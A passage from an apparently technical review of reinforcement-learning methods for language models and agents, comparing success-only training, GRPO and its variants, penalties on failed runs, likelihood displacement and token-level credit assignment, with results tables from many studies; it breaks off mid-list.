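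R3L spends half of its runs on ordinary attempts. After each one, the model writes a diagnosis of where the attempt went wrong, then restarts from that turn with the diagnosis as guidance. The trainer removes the guidance from the recorded text so that the model learns to make the correction unprompted. It gives no gradient to the turns before the restart. It then sets the advantage of the best runs in the group to 3, triples any other positive advantages, and leaves negative ones unchanged. If every run in a group scored zero, all of them would tie for best, and this rule, taken literally, would give each an advantage of 3. A pass-or-fail trainer would have to exclude such groups.

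On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model earned an average reward of 0.928 when trained with R3L and 0.720 with GRPO. R3L without the amplification scored 0.881, so most of the gain came from its other parts. In a more direct test, Shi and colleagues added the amplification to ordinary GRPO, and the reward rose from 0.720 to 0.807 on ALFWorld and from 0.614 to 0.648 on WebShop. When they updated the sampler's copy of the model only every ten steps, ordinary GRPO collapsed on ALFWorld after peaking at 0.389, while the amplified version reached 0.778.

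These experiments support the method better than its theory does. In a group with both passes and failures, GRPO's advantages always sum to zero. R3L's formula for the minimum amplification compares the total for passes with the total for failures, so it gives exactly 1 however many runs fail. The number of failures alone therefore can't explain why a factor of 3 should help.

### Keeping the harmless steps of failed runs

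Another variation trains the model to imitate parts of failed runs without penalising the rest. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) examined 20 failed software-repair runs by hand and judged at most 24% of the steps to be mistakes. The runs came from SWE-smith, a collection of about 25,000 runs. Standard practice would discard the 61% that failed.

The method gives each step a weight of 1 or 0 in the imitation loss. Every step of a successful run gets 1. For failed runs, a critic model (Claude 4 Sonnet) labels each step, and harmful steps get 0. The harmful steps stay in the context, so the model being trained can learn how the agent recovered from a mistake without learning to make it. Labelling 5,000 failed runs cost $660.

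Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on different selections of runs and tested each resulting model seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful runs and 5,000 failed runs, harmful steps masked in the failed runs | 32.2% |
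| The same 10,000 runs, harmful steps masked in both kinds | 29.4% |

Adding the masked failures raised the score by 1.3 points over training on successes alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. The gain is small, given that two models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. The critic was also weak. On 444 human-labelled steps, it flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. These errors may explain why also masking steps in successful runs lowered the score. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a gain of more than 2 points from a simpler rule, masking steps that triggered error messages, except those that reproduced the bug or ran tests.

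Training on failed runs alone raised the score from 7.0% to 28.5%, but a stronger model had produced those runs. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a plainer account of the same work, explains that the student learns the teacher's better reasoning and tool use even when the teacher fails. A model that imitates its own failed runs has no stronger teacher to learn from, so the result doesn't show that masking would help in self-training.

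### Wasted runs and unsolved tasks

The obvious objection to success-only training is that it wastes compute on failed runs. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, the trainer needs an average of 20 runs to get one it can use. GRPO wastes many of the same runs, because groups without a success produce no gradient. In groups with both successes and failures, though, GRPO uses the failures to make its gradient estimate less noisy.

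Sampling more runs helps only where the model sometimes succeeds. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that their loop stops improving once the model can't solve any new problems. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 solved about 35% of the WebShop training tasks, and roughly half of the rest remained unsolved after several rounds of success-only training. Making six attempts per task instead of one raised the final success rate from 52.0% to only 53.6%.

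Supporters usually respond by finding ways to produce more successful runs. Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer as a hint, then removed the hint from the training text. Singh and colleagues found in early experiments that such hints produced many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. *Re-ReST* (2024) uses a reflector to obtain better samples for training agents.

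Lan and colleagues instead restarted their model from several points along GPT-4's failed runs. If it succeeded from one of those points, they treated GPT-4's earlier actions as useful and trained on them. With the same six attempts per task in each round, this raised the success rate from 53.6% to 58.4%. Adding runs from the cheaper GPT-3.5 and more attempts raised it to 62.0%. The method needs an environment that can return to an intermediate state, but it lets the model learn from failed runs without lowering any run's probability.

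### Removing the penalties from GRPO

In a more direct test, Deng and colleagues removed the penalties for failure from GRPO by setting every negative advantage to 0. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 19.1% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 41.1% after full GRPO and 39.8% after GRPO without the penalties. Learning from successes alone therefore produced about 94% of full GRPO's improvement.

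The 1.3-point drop is weak evidence. About half of it comes from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where the success-only model solved one fewer. Most of the rest comes from a set of olympiad problems, and on another benchmark the success-only model did better. Removing the penalties also reduces the weight of tasks that the model usually solves, so the ablation changes more than the treatment of failures. With fresh runs and large groups, successes supply on average a share of GRPO's update equal to the task's failure rate. That share is three quarters at a 25% solve rate and one quarter at 75%.

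In a later test, one model's score dropped much more. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained three small models on 1,800 school-level problems. Removing the penalties lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 37.3% to 35.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 20.1% to 19.8% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average fell from 25.6% to 17.0%, below the 19.8% it had scored before training. They conclude that negative feedback is essential. But their reward included 0.1 for correct formatting, so in a group with no correct answer, a well-formatted wrong answer could score above the group's average and become more likely, which would never happen with a trainer that keeps only runs whose tests pass.

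For agents, the closest comparison comes from Shi and colleagues, who tested plain success-only training against GRPO on three models and three environments. Success-only training scored lower in eight of the nine combinations. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap was small on ALFWorld (0.914 against 0.933) and WebShop (0.682 against 0.709). It was much larger on ScienceWorld (0.201 against 0.378), a set of long science tasks that were harder for both methods.

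## The case for lowering the probability of failed runs

Deng and colleagues removed the penalties from GRPO and kept most of its benefit. Zhu and colleagues did the opposite on mathematics problems, training only on the penalties for failed runs. Their result is the main evidence that a model can learn something from failed runs alone.

### Training on wrong answers alone

With rewards of +1 and −1, the training objective splits into one part that makes correct responses more likely and another that makes incorrect responses less likely. Zhu and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each part, and two more on both parts together, one with PPO and one with GRPO. They trained on the 7,500 competition-style problems in MATH, using batches of 1,024 problems with eight responses to each. They had to switch off the usual normalisation in the runs that used only one part, because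 subtracting the average from a batch in which every reward is −1 leaves only zeros.

They then sampled 256 responses to each test problem and calculated pass@k for k from 1 to 256. The table gives part of the curves, in percent.

| Training | MATH, k=1 | MATH, k=16 | MATH, k=256 | AIME 2025, k=1 | AIME 2025, k=256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
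| Incorrect responses only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

The model that was never rewarded for correct answers came within a point of GRPO at pass@1 and beat it at high k. Success-only training raised pass@1 but made the model less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. On MATH, it fell behind the untrained model with as few as four attempts (81.6% against 83.7%).

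Some of these gaps are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 50.0% is one problem. On MATH, the model scored 96.9% both before and after failure-only training, so the training made it more reliable without increasing the share of problems it could solve at least once. The comparison with GRPO and PPO is also uneven, because those two runs included a penalty for drifting from the starting model and the one-sided runs didn't.

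Zhu and colleagues explain the curves in terms of entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over its possible next tokens. Entropy on the test problems stayed close to the untrained model's level under failure-only training and dropped quickly under success-only training. Entropy under PPO and GRPO was in between.

Their second model, Qwen3-4B, has a thinking mode in which it writes out long reasoning before answering. They trained it with this mode off. On MATH, failure-only training reached 94.0% at pass@1 and 98.0% at pass@64, and GRPO reached 93.9% and 98.2%. Success-only training didn't improve the model. But with thinking mode on, the model scored 94.5% and 97.8% before this training, so the penalties may mostly have brought back an ability it already had.

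### Why penalties alone can work

The arithmetic of baselines makes this result less strange. Success-only training is REINFORCE with a baseline of 0. Failure-only training is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1, which gives a pass 1 − 1 = 0 and a failure 0 − 1 = −1. A constant baseline doesn't change the average gradient on fresh runs, so the two kinds of training point in the same direction on average. (For Zhu and colleagues' models this is only approximately true, because their loss divides by response length and they made several updates per batch.)

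The individual steps are very different, though. Suppose a problem has two correct answers with a probability of 0.3 each and a wrong answer with a probability of 0.4. Rewarding the first correct answer changes the three logits by +0.7, −0.3 and −0.4, which suppresses the other correct answer. Penalising the wrong answer changes them by +0.3, +0.3 and −0.6, so both correct answers gain. On average, each method raises each correct answer's logit by 0.12 per sample. But because each success-only update favours one correct answer over the other, an answer that gets ahead by luck will appear more often and collect more rewards.

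Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation. A penalty shifts probability to the other tokens in proportion to the probability they already have, so it reorders answers the model already found plausible and doesn't introduce new ones. Penalties also stop once the model no longer gets a problem wrong, whereas success-only training keeps reinforcing answers the model has mastered. Their claim that penalties are gentle doesn't hold for rare tokens under the loss they list for training, because that loss uses the importance ratio and so gives the ordinary log-probability gradient on fresh runs.

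This account works only if the model's next choice is a good one. If it isn't, most of the freed probability goes to another mistake. The size of this problem follows from the rule that ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own runs, which means that the contributions of passes and failures cancel. For a task with success rate p:

average push from penalising a failure = p/(1 − p) × average push from rewarding a success

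At a 63% success rate, about where Qwen2.5-Math-7B started on MATH, penalizing a failed run raises the success rate 1.7 times as much, on average, as rewarding a successful one. At 5%, a penalty helps only one nineteenth as much as a reward, and at 1%, one ninety-ninth as much. Individual penalty updates don't get smaller as the success rate falls, but their directions become less related, so they are mostly noise. Penalties are therefore better suited than rewards to a model that usually succeeds, but less suited to one that usually fails.

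Zhu and colleagues still recommend training on successes, because performance got noticeably worse after hundreds of gradient steps on failures alone. Their proposed objective, Weighted-REINFORCE, keeps the full penalty of −1 for a failure and cuts the reward for a success to +0.1, which is equivalent to a baseline of about 0.91. It matched PPO's 76.6% at pass@1 on MATH, reached 56.7% at pass@256 on AIME 2025, and didn't decline late in training.

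### A second study reaches a different conclusion

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran the same kind of comparison on three models and concluded that training on only passing or only failing samples harms reasoning. They compared these runs with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which all samples pass or all fail.

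The results differed by model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which both teams used, training on only successes or only failures raised the training reward, though less than DAPO did, and failure-only training matched DAPO's pass@32. The two studies therefore roughly agree on this model. On Qwen3-8B-Base, failure-only training made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, while success-only training taught the model to guess answers without reasoning. On a version of Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, either method alone made the model worse.

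Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to penalties that keep moving probability away from likely tokens. If the model's second choice is also wrong, the trainer penalises that next, and after enough rounds the probability ends up on tokens unrelated to the problem.

Several design differences could have made this more likely. Tang and colleagues split each batch of 512 problems into mini-batches of 32, which gives 16 updates per batch. Zhu and colleagues' settings give four, if both teams counted in problems. With more updates per batch, more penalties apply to outdated responses. Tang and colleagues also trained on a different problem set (DAPO-Math) and left out the small entropy bonus that Zhu and colleagues used. They ran every model for 300 steps, which is long enough for the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw to appear. Tang and colleagues also found that penalties widened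 the gap between the token probabilities computed by the sampler and by the trainer. Neither team varied these settings one at a time, so the cause is still unknown.

Another candidate is how well the model knew the task beforehand. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested failure-only training on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it works mainly where the model already has a high pass@k, as Qwen does on mathematics. On unfamiliar tasks it taught the models little, although it kept their entropy stable. Ordinary reinforcement learning still worked on those tasks, and raised Qwen's success rate on a set of logic puzzles from 1.5% to 42.6%. The weak results of failure-only training on unfamiliar tasks fit the p/(1 − p) rule, since penalties are almost pure noise at a 1.5% success rate.

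Familiarity doesn't fully explain the results, however. Failure-only training also damaged the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which was the best of Tang and colleagues' three models at mathematics. After GRPO, it scored 59.4% on AIME 2024, against 26.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Both teams' results favour giving failures more weight than GRPO does, though the teams disagree about whether training on failures alone is enough. In Tang and colleagues' main comparison, Weighted-REINFORCE had a higher average score than GRPO and DAPO on all three models (37.4% against 35.0% and 36.3% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B). In their own tests of different weights, the best setting counted failures twice as heavily as successes.

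### From one answer to many turns

This argument fits mathematics well because the model writes one response, its success rate is often above 50%, and a wrong answer usually means that the reasoning went wrong somewhere. The argument is weaker for an agent that starts with a success rate below 15%, because of the p/(1 − p) rule. An agent's failed runs can also contain dozens of sensible commands, and the penalty applies to those too. The argument should fit agents better as they improve. For example, the 27-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained solved 70% of its benchmark at the start of training.

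There are few direct tests on agents. Tang and colleagues lacked the budget for agent experiments. *ResRL* (2026) includes comparisons with failure-only training on mathematics, code and function calls, but not on its long agent tasks.

In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) report the nearest test with executed code. They trained Qwen3 models to solve programming problems in a single response, using only the few public tests that come with each problem. A solution that fails such a test is certainly wrong, but 21% to 65% of the 4-billion-parameter model's passing solutions were also wrong, depending on the benchmark, so they penalised failures and never rewarded passes. On CodeContests, pass@16 for that model rose from 41.2% to 50.5%, compared with 43.8% for GRPO and 47.6% for Weighted-REINFORCE. This setting favours penalties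 because GRPO was rewarding many wrong programs, and pass@16 also favours methods that preserve variety.

Xu and colleagues also prevent the penalty from pushing down a failed response's probability without limit, as ordinary penalties can. Their loss compares the response's current probability with its probability under a fixed reference model. The gradient has full strength when the two are equal and shrinks towards zero as the response becomes less likely.

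For agents that call tools, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) added a penalty on bad calls to ordinary imitation training. Accuracy on multi-turn tasks was 3.8 points higher than for a control trained for the same 300 steps without the penalty. In an earlier round, the penalty covered everything up to the end of the turn, including the closing tag that good calls also need. All the penalised models then did worse than the control, scoring between 15.9% and 65.1% on one test set, where the control scored 80.3%. The training curves did not show the problem, because the penalty loss fell to zero as intended.

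*FC-SWE* (2026) uses failures in software repair differently, by showing the agent its failed patch and the test feedback before a second attempt. Removing that information during training lowered the share of issues solved within two attempts from 52.8% to 47.9%. In another variant, the trainer gave the failed first attempt a reward of 1 whenever the second one succeeded. Training success dropped partway through, then recovered, which suggests that the trainer should mark a failed attempt as a failure even when it leads to a success.

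### When every run in the group fails

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all fail, and such groups are common. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that in training on reasoning problems, nearly 45% of groups had no successes early on and about 35% still had none at the end, even with 16 attempts per problem. For search agents, *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a share of 25% to 30% for most of training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and model performance. This is weak evidence for the value of learning from these groups, because a weaker model fails more often anyway.

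The simplest remedy is to penalise every run in a group where all of them fail. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary successful run to every group before calculating the advantages. Under its formula, each run in a group of eight failures gets an advantage of about −0.33 instead of 0. In a group of eight with one success, the advantage of the successful run falls from 2.47 to 1.76, and that of each failed run falls from −0.35 to −0.50.

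Xu and colleagues do the opposite, although their method relies entirely on penalties. They multiply each penalty by the share of runs in the group that passed, so an all-fail group adds nothing to the update. They reason that such a group shows what to avoid but not where the probability should go. The p/(1 − p) rule supports this choice on very hard tasks. At a 1% success rate, eight penalties together provide about 8% of the useful push of one success. At 25%, where a group of eight fails completely about one time in ten, they provide 2.7 times the useful push of one success. Identifying which kind of task produced an all-fail group requires a record of earlier attempts.

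The failures in one group may also have little in common. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed runs by a model that could execute code. Four used up their 8,192-token limit without running anything, and a fifth was cut off after one failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the turn limit and settled on a wrong algorithm. A uniform penalty would apply equally to all eight runs.

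Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, learn more from these groups without penalising them. Their method, SPLICE, picks one failed run and has a much larger model choose a point where the run could still have succeeded. The larger model writes three short continuations from that point, and the agent in training tries three times to finish the task from the end of each one. The trainer discards continuations that never lead to a success and trains the agent to imitate the others, giving more weight to those that lead to success more often.

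In one example, an agent had to fix a division-by-zero error that occurred when saving an empty array. It changed a size setting from zero to one, which fixed the reported case but still failed a test. SPLICE went back to the point before the first edit, and the agent made three attempts after each of three continuations from there. It succeeded in none after the first, one after the second and all three after the third, so the second and third continuations received weights of about 0.12 and 0.88.

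| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-bench Verified | 11.2% | 15.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 16.4% | 20.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% | 58.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, BrowseComp-Plus | 42.5% | 46.2% | 50.7% |

Some of the gain surely comes from the larger model's help. But when Hou and colleagues had that model write complete solutions to the failed tasks instead, Qwen3-8B reached only 19.7% on SWE-bench Verified. SPLICE also solved 18.9% of the training tasks that the agent had initially failed, compared with 8.1% for GRPO. The experiment shows that a failed run can be a useful starting point for finding a success, but it has no version that penalises all-fail groups, so it doesn't settle whether penalties would have helped as well.

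### When every run in the group passes

Groups of eight passes are just as useless to GRPO, and they become more common as a model improves. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to use them by adding failures on purpose. They selected 4,300 MATH problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts. During training, they replaced two of the eight responses with ones the same model had written when told to answer incorrectly. GRPO then treats the group like any other with six passes and two failures.

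The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 28.9% with GRPO to 31.5%, and the 4-billion-parameter model's rose from 38.7% to 41.2%. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.7 points.

Two controls suggest that the gain requires complete, coherent mistakes for the trainer to penalise. Yang and colleagues first made a wrong response by changing only the final answer of a correct one. The 4-billion-parameter model then scored 33.4%, well below GRPO, presumably because the penalty fell on sound reasoning. They also tried adding two imaginary failures with no text, which gives the correct responses a positive advantage without penalising anything, and the model scored 32.9%.

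This problem is less pressing for agents so far. Only 342 of Hou and colleagues' 3,200 repair tasks were ones the untrained agent almost always solved. A deliberately wrong patch may also look quite different from the mistakes an agent makes when trying to succeed.

Added failures can also target a single habit. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) steers a model's internal activity to make it repeat itself endlessly, and adds one such run to each group. Repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary training at all three model sizes tested, and general ability held up. Endless repetition is a good target for a penalty because it is almost always wrong and appears too rarely in ordinary runs to be penalised often.

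### Heavier penalties for recurring mistakes

*PEARL* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies extra penalties to multi-turn agents. It builds on ARPO, a relative of GRPO that sometimes branches partway through a run to try a different continuation. When two branches share a history but end with different rewards, PEARL finds the first token where they differ and records a numerical fingerprint of each choice. It stores fingerprints from the worse and better branches in separate memories and keeps only those from the last 25 updates.

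Every ten updates, PEARL groups similar fingerprints and discards any group from the failure memory that also matches successful choices. If a new choice on a losing branch matches one of the remaining groups, the trainer multiplies the negative advantages from the point of difference to the end of that action by a factor between 1 and about 2.7. All other advantages stay the same, so the rest of the failed run still receives its ordinary penalty.

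The filter matters because failed runs contain many of the same good steps as successful ones. On AppWorld, a set of tasks that agents carry out by writing code for simulated phone apps, agents often looked up how the contacts function works in failed runs. They did the same in successful runs, so PEARL did not penalize this step. It did penalize a group of calls to the alarm function that lacked the required login token, because the app rejected them each time.

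With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, PEARL solved 57.0% of AppWorld's normal tasks and 30.2% of its harder ones, averaged over three training runs. ARPO solved 53.4% and 29.0%, and GRPO 52.4% and 24.4%. PEARL's gain over ARPO on the harder tasks is smaller than the variation between ARPO's own runs. On ALFWorld, PEARL reached 97.9% with the 4-billion-parameter model, and the best alternative reached 95.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, PEARL came second.

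In single-run ablations of PEARL without the filter, strengthening only the penalties gave 52.6% on the normal tasks, strengthening only the rewards gave 44.6%, and strengthening both gave 47.0%. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, improved GRPO by tripling the advantages of successful runs. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Shi and colleagues amplified whole runs while PEARL amplified particular recurring choices.

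Even the best of those three scores is no higher than plain ARPO's average of 53.4%. Extra penalties helped only after the filter had removed the choices that successful runs shared, which raised the score to 57.7%. The team also tried placing the extra penalties at random positions in the same failed runs, while keeping the filter, the number of penalised tokens and the size of the multiplier the same. The score fell to 49.2%, below the score with no extra penalties.

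## The case for penalising only parts of a failed run

PEARL aims its extra penalties at recurring mistakes, but it still applies the ordinary penalty to the many correct steps in a failed run. Some researchers therefore penalise only part of a failed run. Their case holds only if whole-run penalties do damage that the successful runs don't repair, and if the trainer has a practical way to tell which parts deserve a penalty.

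### When the freed probability goes to the wrong token

As in the earlier three-token example, penalising a real mistake can also make the correct token less likely. The effect is stronger when one token dominates. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The model writes C, which is wrong, and the trainer takes one unit gradient step against C's log-probability. The step changes the three logits by +0.05, +0.90 and −0.95. The table shows the result, along with the result if the model had written B and the trainer had penalised B in the same way.

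| Token | Before | After penalising C | After penalising B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.969 | 0.886 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.057 |

If B is the correct token, the penalty on C raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.969. If A is correct, the same penalty cuts that chance by more than half, because B gains all the probability that C loses and some of A's as well. A second step against the same recorded C would reduce A's probability to about 0.009.

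Sampling new runs from the current model limits the damage. If A is correct, B and C are both mistakes, and the model writes B 18 times as often as C. Each penalty on B raises A's probability by 0.007 and each penalty on C lowers it by 0.027, so A's probability rises on average. It falls when a small batch contains C but not B, or when the trainer keeps reusing an old failed run.

### Likelihood displacement

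Deng and colleagues found a similar effect, likelihood displacement, in GRPO. It occurs when penalising incorrect responses makes the probability of correct ones fall, or rise less than expected. Researchers already knew of it from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Deng and colleagues tested for it one maths question at a time. They sampled eight responses per question and kept the questions with both correct and incorrect responses. For each of these, they reset the model to its starting weights, made a single GRPO update, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses. For comparison, they repeated the update with every negative advantage set to zero.

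Correct responses gained much more probability without the penalties, several times as much on many questions. With the penalties, some correct responses became less likely, including a large share of those from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On some questions, though, the correct responses of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained more probability with the penalties than without them.

The smallest gains came on questions where the incorrect responses were nearly right, or gave the right answer in the wrong format. In one partly correct response, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. It listed the primes correctly and chose the right method, but left 29 out of the final list and answered 8 instead of 9. Penalising that response also penalises the method that correct responses use.

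In the theory behind these results, the effect of one token's penalty on another token depends on two similarities. The first is between the model's hidden states at the two positions. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes from the text so far and then converts into logits. The second is between the prediction errors at the two positions. A prediction error is a list with 1 for the token written and 0 for every other token, minus the model's probability for each token. For the model's last layer, the effect is the product of the two similarities.

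In the three-token example, the hidden state is the same whichever token the model writes. The prediction error is (0.95, −0.90, −0.05) for A and (−0.05, −0.90, 0.95) for C. Their dot product is +0.715, mainly because both errors contain −0.90 for B. It is positive, so penalising C also lowers A's probability. The dot product for B and A is −0.135, so penalising B raises A's probability.

The same reasoning extends to a group of runs. Let g⁺ be the average gradient of the passing runs' log-probabilities, and g⁻ the average for the failing runs. GRPO moves the weights in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, so after a small step

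change in the passing runs' average log-probability ∝ g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Without penalties, only the first term remains. The passing runs become less likely if the second term is larger than the first, which requires g⁻ to point in a similar direction to g⁺ and to be longer. Improbable tokens produce large prediction errors and therefore long gradients. The most dangerous failures are thus runs that resemble the passing ones but have a low probability.

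Deng and colleagues used a score of this kind to predict on which questions performance would suffer most. It identified five of the ten questions with the smallest gains for one model and six of the ten for another, compared with about two by random guessing.

Their remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token in an incorrect response by its influence on all the correct responses to the same question. The trainer reduces or removes the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold. In the single-update test, NTHR gave correct responses a larger gain than GRPO on every question, and sparing the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less. In full training, NTHR raised the average score on five maths benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The largest gain, from 33.9% to 36.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model, came entirely from one small benchmark, where the model solved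 five more problems.

A follow-up, *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), also reweights individual tokens. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached a pass@256 of 60.0% with one setting of the method and 56.7% with GRPO, a difference of one problem. These results fit the theory, but the differences are too small to show that it matters much for final performance on mathematics.

### How a group cancels shared steps

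GRPO already avoids a net penalty on many correct steps without identifying them. In the earlier group, two runs passed (+1.73 each) and six failed (−0.58 each). If all eight runs begin with the same search, the advantages on that search add up to zero. If both passes but only three of the failures contain it, the advantages add up to +1.73. As long as every run's tokens have equal weight, a step receives a net penalty only if it appears in a larger share of the failures than of the passes.

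*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) reports evidence that this happens during training. The share of tokens that became more likely was very similar in passing and failing runs, as was the share that became less likely, so the sign of a run's advantage poorly predicted whether its tokens became more or less likely. Compared with training on passes alone, GRPO changed template and formatting tokens much less and concentrated its updates on reasoning tokens.

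This suggests a less serious interpretation of the single-update test. A response's log-probability includes its formatting tokens, which benefit little from reinforcement, so some of the increase in probability that correct responses miss under GRPO may be unnecessary.

Cancellation works best when runs have the same text up to the step in question. Agents' runs diverge once the environment returns different replies, so a good command late in a failed run may have no exact match in a successful one. Any cancellation then depends on how similar the hidden states are.

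### Search agents that lose confidence and collapse

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, looked for displacement in agents that answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. The reward depended on whether the agent's answer matched a reference answer, not on the result of running code. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained using the setup of Search-R1, an earlier system in which GRPO training often collapses.

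They describe three phases of training. At first, the log-probability of correct runs barely moves while the reward rises. From about step 60 to step 120, it declines slowly, although the reward is still rising and the gradients look normal. After about step 120, it drops sharply, the gradients grow and training collapses. They repeated the single-update test on checkpoints from this period and found that, at steps 120 to 140, the update lowered the probability of the correct responses for more than half of the samples.

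The middle phase shows that log-probability can fall without the success rate falling. The success rate is the total probability of all passing runs, so it can grow while individual runs become less likely, if the model spreads its probability over more ways of passing. The decline in log-probability may therefore be a useful early warning without being harmful at that point.

Deng and colleagues attribute the collapse to penalties on good searches in failed runs. They counted the first search of a failed run as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful run's search. By step 140, about 60% of failed runs began with a correct search. The first action's log-probability also fell faster than the second's, which is consistent with the trainer penalising good searches. But the cancellation argument implies that a search that appears in 60% of failures and nearly all successes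 should still receive a net reward, so the 60% figure alone doesn't prove their explanation.

Search results add a second problem, because they contain text that the model didn't write and wouldn't have predicted. The model assigned lower probabilities to its own responses in runs with more rounds of searching. Lower probabilities produce larger prediction errors, which strengthen the penalties and lower the probabilities further. Deng and colleagues call this a death spiral. The length of the responses and the number of valid searches hardly changed before the collapse, so longer runs don't explain the collapse.

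Their remedy keeps the penalties on failed runs and protects the other runs. For every run with an advantage of zero or more, a regulariser (an extra term in the loss) compares each token's log-probability with its log-probability under the model that generated the run. It acts only if an action as a whole has become less likely, and then only on the tokens that fell. If the log-probabilities of three tokens in an action change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, the action's log-probability has fallen by 0.3 and the extra loss is 0.4 before weighting. If they change by −0.1, +0.3 and −0.1, the action's log-probability has risen, so there is no extra loss. The two models are identical on the first update from a fresh batch, so the term can act only from the second update.

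The table gives the average share of questions answered correctly on seven benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | With the regulariser | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Base | 0.312 | 0.360 | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B Base, answers less protected | 0.312 | 0.440 | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 0.350 | 0.480 | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 | 22.0% |

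The variant in the second row protects final answers less, to stop the model from answering after a single search. Deng and colleagues report a 45.2% gain for it, but that figure matches the gain over a GRPO model that scored 0.303 and was trained on only one of the two question sets. The gain over the GRPO model trained on both sets is 41.0%.

The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before each collapse. This favours GRPO, but the comparison still doesn't separate the effect of better updates from that of longer useful training. In one test, GRPO collapsed at around step 200. A regulariser weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it for at least 500 steps. The regulariser clearly stabilises training, but this doesn't show that penalties on good searches caused the collapse, because the regulariser would resist a fall in probability from any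 cause.

### Choosing which tokens to spare

A more direct approach is to change the penalties themselves. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines agents that solve mathematics problems by running code. During GRPO training, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The tool-using model called its tool about as often as before, but fewer calls ran successfully.

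Tool calls receive a net penalty whenever failed runs contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones, even if most runs pass. This is because the trainer, in this version of GRPO, counts a run's reward once for each of its turns when it computes the average and standard deviation. Suppose six runs pass, with two turns and 40 tool-call tokens each, and two fail, with four turns and 160 tool-call tokens each. The advantages are +0.82 for a pass and −1.22 for a failure. Multiplying these by the number of tool-call tokens gives a total of about +196 for the passes and −392 for the failures, so the net effect is a penalty even though three quarters of the runs passed.

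Retries make this more likely. After a call fails, the model tends to try again, which adds tool calls to runs that often end in failure. If a retry works but the final answer is wrong, the trainer penalises the retry as well. Averaging the loss over all tokens in a batch gives long failed runs extra weight. In 73.6% of batches, switching from equal weight per run to this averaging turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative. These totals show only whether training pushes tool calls up or down overall, not how far each token's probability moves.

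The proposed method, transition-aware credit assignment (TACA), makes three changes:

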